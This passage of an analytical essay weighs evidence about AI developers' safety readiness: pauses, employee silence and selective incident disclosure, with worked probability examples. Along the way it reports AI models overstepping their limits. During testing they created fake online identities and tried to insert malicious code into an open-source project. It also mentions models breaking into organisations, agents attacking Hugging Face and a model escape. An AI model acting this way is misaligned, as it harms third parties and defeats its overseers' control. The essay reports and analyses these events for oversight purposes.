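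Its public statements in the following weeks were not much help. On 19 August, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that the company had just insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. These steps are a good sign of the company's willingness to act, but a reader who had relied on its earlier assurance would have been misled about whether any slowdown was needed. Companies reassure the public whether or not things are going well, so such statements should hardly change a reader's estimate of whether a developer is on track.

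The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cybersecurity testing, according to Axios's August report on Astra's delay. Models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Without the number of attempts, these counts are weak evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to misbehave. If the institute ran Mythos 5 eight times as often as Sol, the two models might have misbehaved at about the same rate. The institute's results and the three break-ins may also reflect the same tendency in Mythos 5, in which case they are not fully independent evidence.

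### Why a pause is ambiguous

A company that stops work for safety reasons shows poor readiness, because its safeguards were behind, but also good judgement, because someone was able to stop the work.

Suppose that a developer's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or behind, and that its leaders are equally likely to be willing or unwilling to stop. If these are unrelated, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. Suppose too that the developer pauses only if its safeguards are behind and its leaders are willing to stop. A pause would then prove that both conditions hold. If there is no pause, the other three combinations remain, each with a 33% chance. The probability that the safeguards are behind falls from 50% to 33%, and so does the probability that the leaders are willing to stop. But the probability of the most dangerous combination, in which the safeguards are behind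 and the leaders are unwilling to stop, rises from 25% to 33%.

A developer that pauses looks worse than one that has never needed to, but better than one that needed to and didn't. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these two describes a developer that hasn't paused. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are an example. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the pause a positive sign, but what mattered to her was whether developers gave themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing guaranteed they would. The escape in September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, suggests that the company had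 not taken quite enough time.

Some delays reveal little about a company because the decision came from outside. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. These episodes are evidence about what officials feared, but they don't show that either company would have stopped on its own.

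### Silence and the penalty for openness

The absence of warnings from staff is only weak evidence that a developer is ready. Suppose that a developer has a 50% chance of being unready, and that in a given year employees speak out at 30% of unready developers and 15% of ready ones. A warning doubles the odds that the developer is unready, which raises the probability to 67%. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.82, which lowers the probability only to 45%. At companies that punish criticism, the figures might be 4% and 2%. Silence would then lower the probability only to 49.5%, while a warning would still raise it to 67%.

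Fear probably keeps many employees quiet. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI has since released former staff from the old non-disparagement terms, but in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. Although Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the July 2026 letter, 267 of its 1,134 launch-day signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

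thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from that list. Nobody should conclude that its staff have less to worry about, since xAI came seventh of nine in the Future of Life Institute's ratings that month.

Company disclosures have a similar bias. The public knows about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 because the company described it in a Risk Report. Axios highlighted Anthropic's statement that staff used the model "heavily" for coding and generating data, along with the growing risks the company acknowledged. A rival with an equally capable internal model would not have drawn this coverage if it had published no such report.

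Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has five serious incidents in a year and publishes four of them. A rival has 20 and publishes two. Anyone who compares the published totals will think Larkfield's record is twice as bad, though it had a quarter as many incidents. If customers and regulators react to the totals, Larkfield will have a reason to publish fewer next year.

One remedy is to weigh a sign partly by how it became public. An incident that a company found and reported itself is weaker evidence against it than one that a victim or a leaker revealed, because an unready company is less likely to find its own failures and perhaps less willing to admit them. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the attack is stronger evidence against OpenAI than it would have been if OpenAI had promptly reported it. Another remedy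 is to compare companies only on information that all of them must provide, and to count a missing report against the company that failed to publish it.

However, being open about incidents does not excuse them. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the company's disclosure did not help the victims. A developer could also publish many minor incidents to look honest while hiding a major one. The fairest comparison would use the rate of serious incidents per test or per hour of use, with an outsider checking that the list of incidents was complete. No developer publishes that yet, so a company with a short public list of failures is about as likely to be hiding them as to rarely have any.
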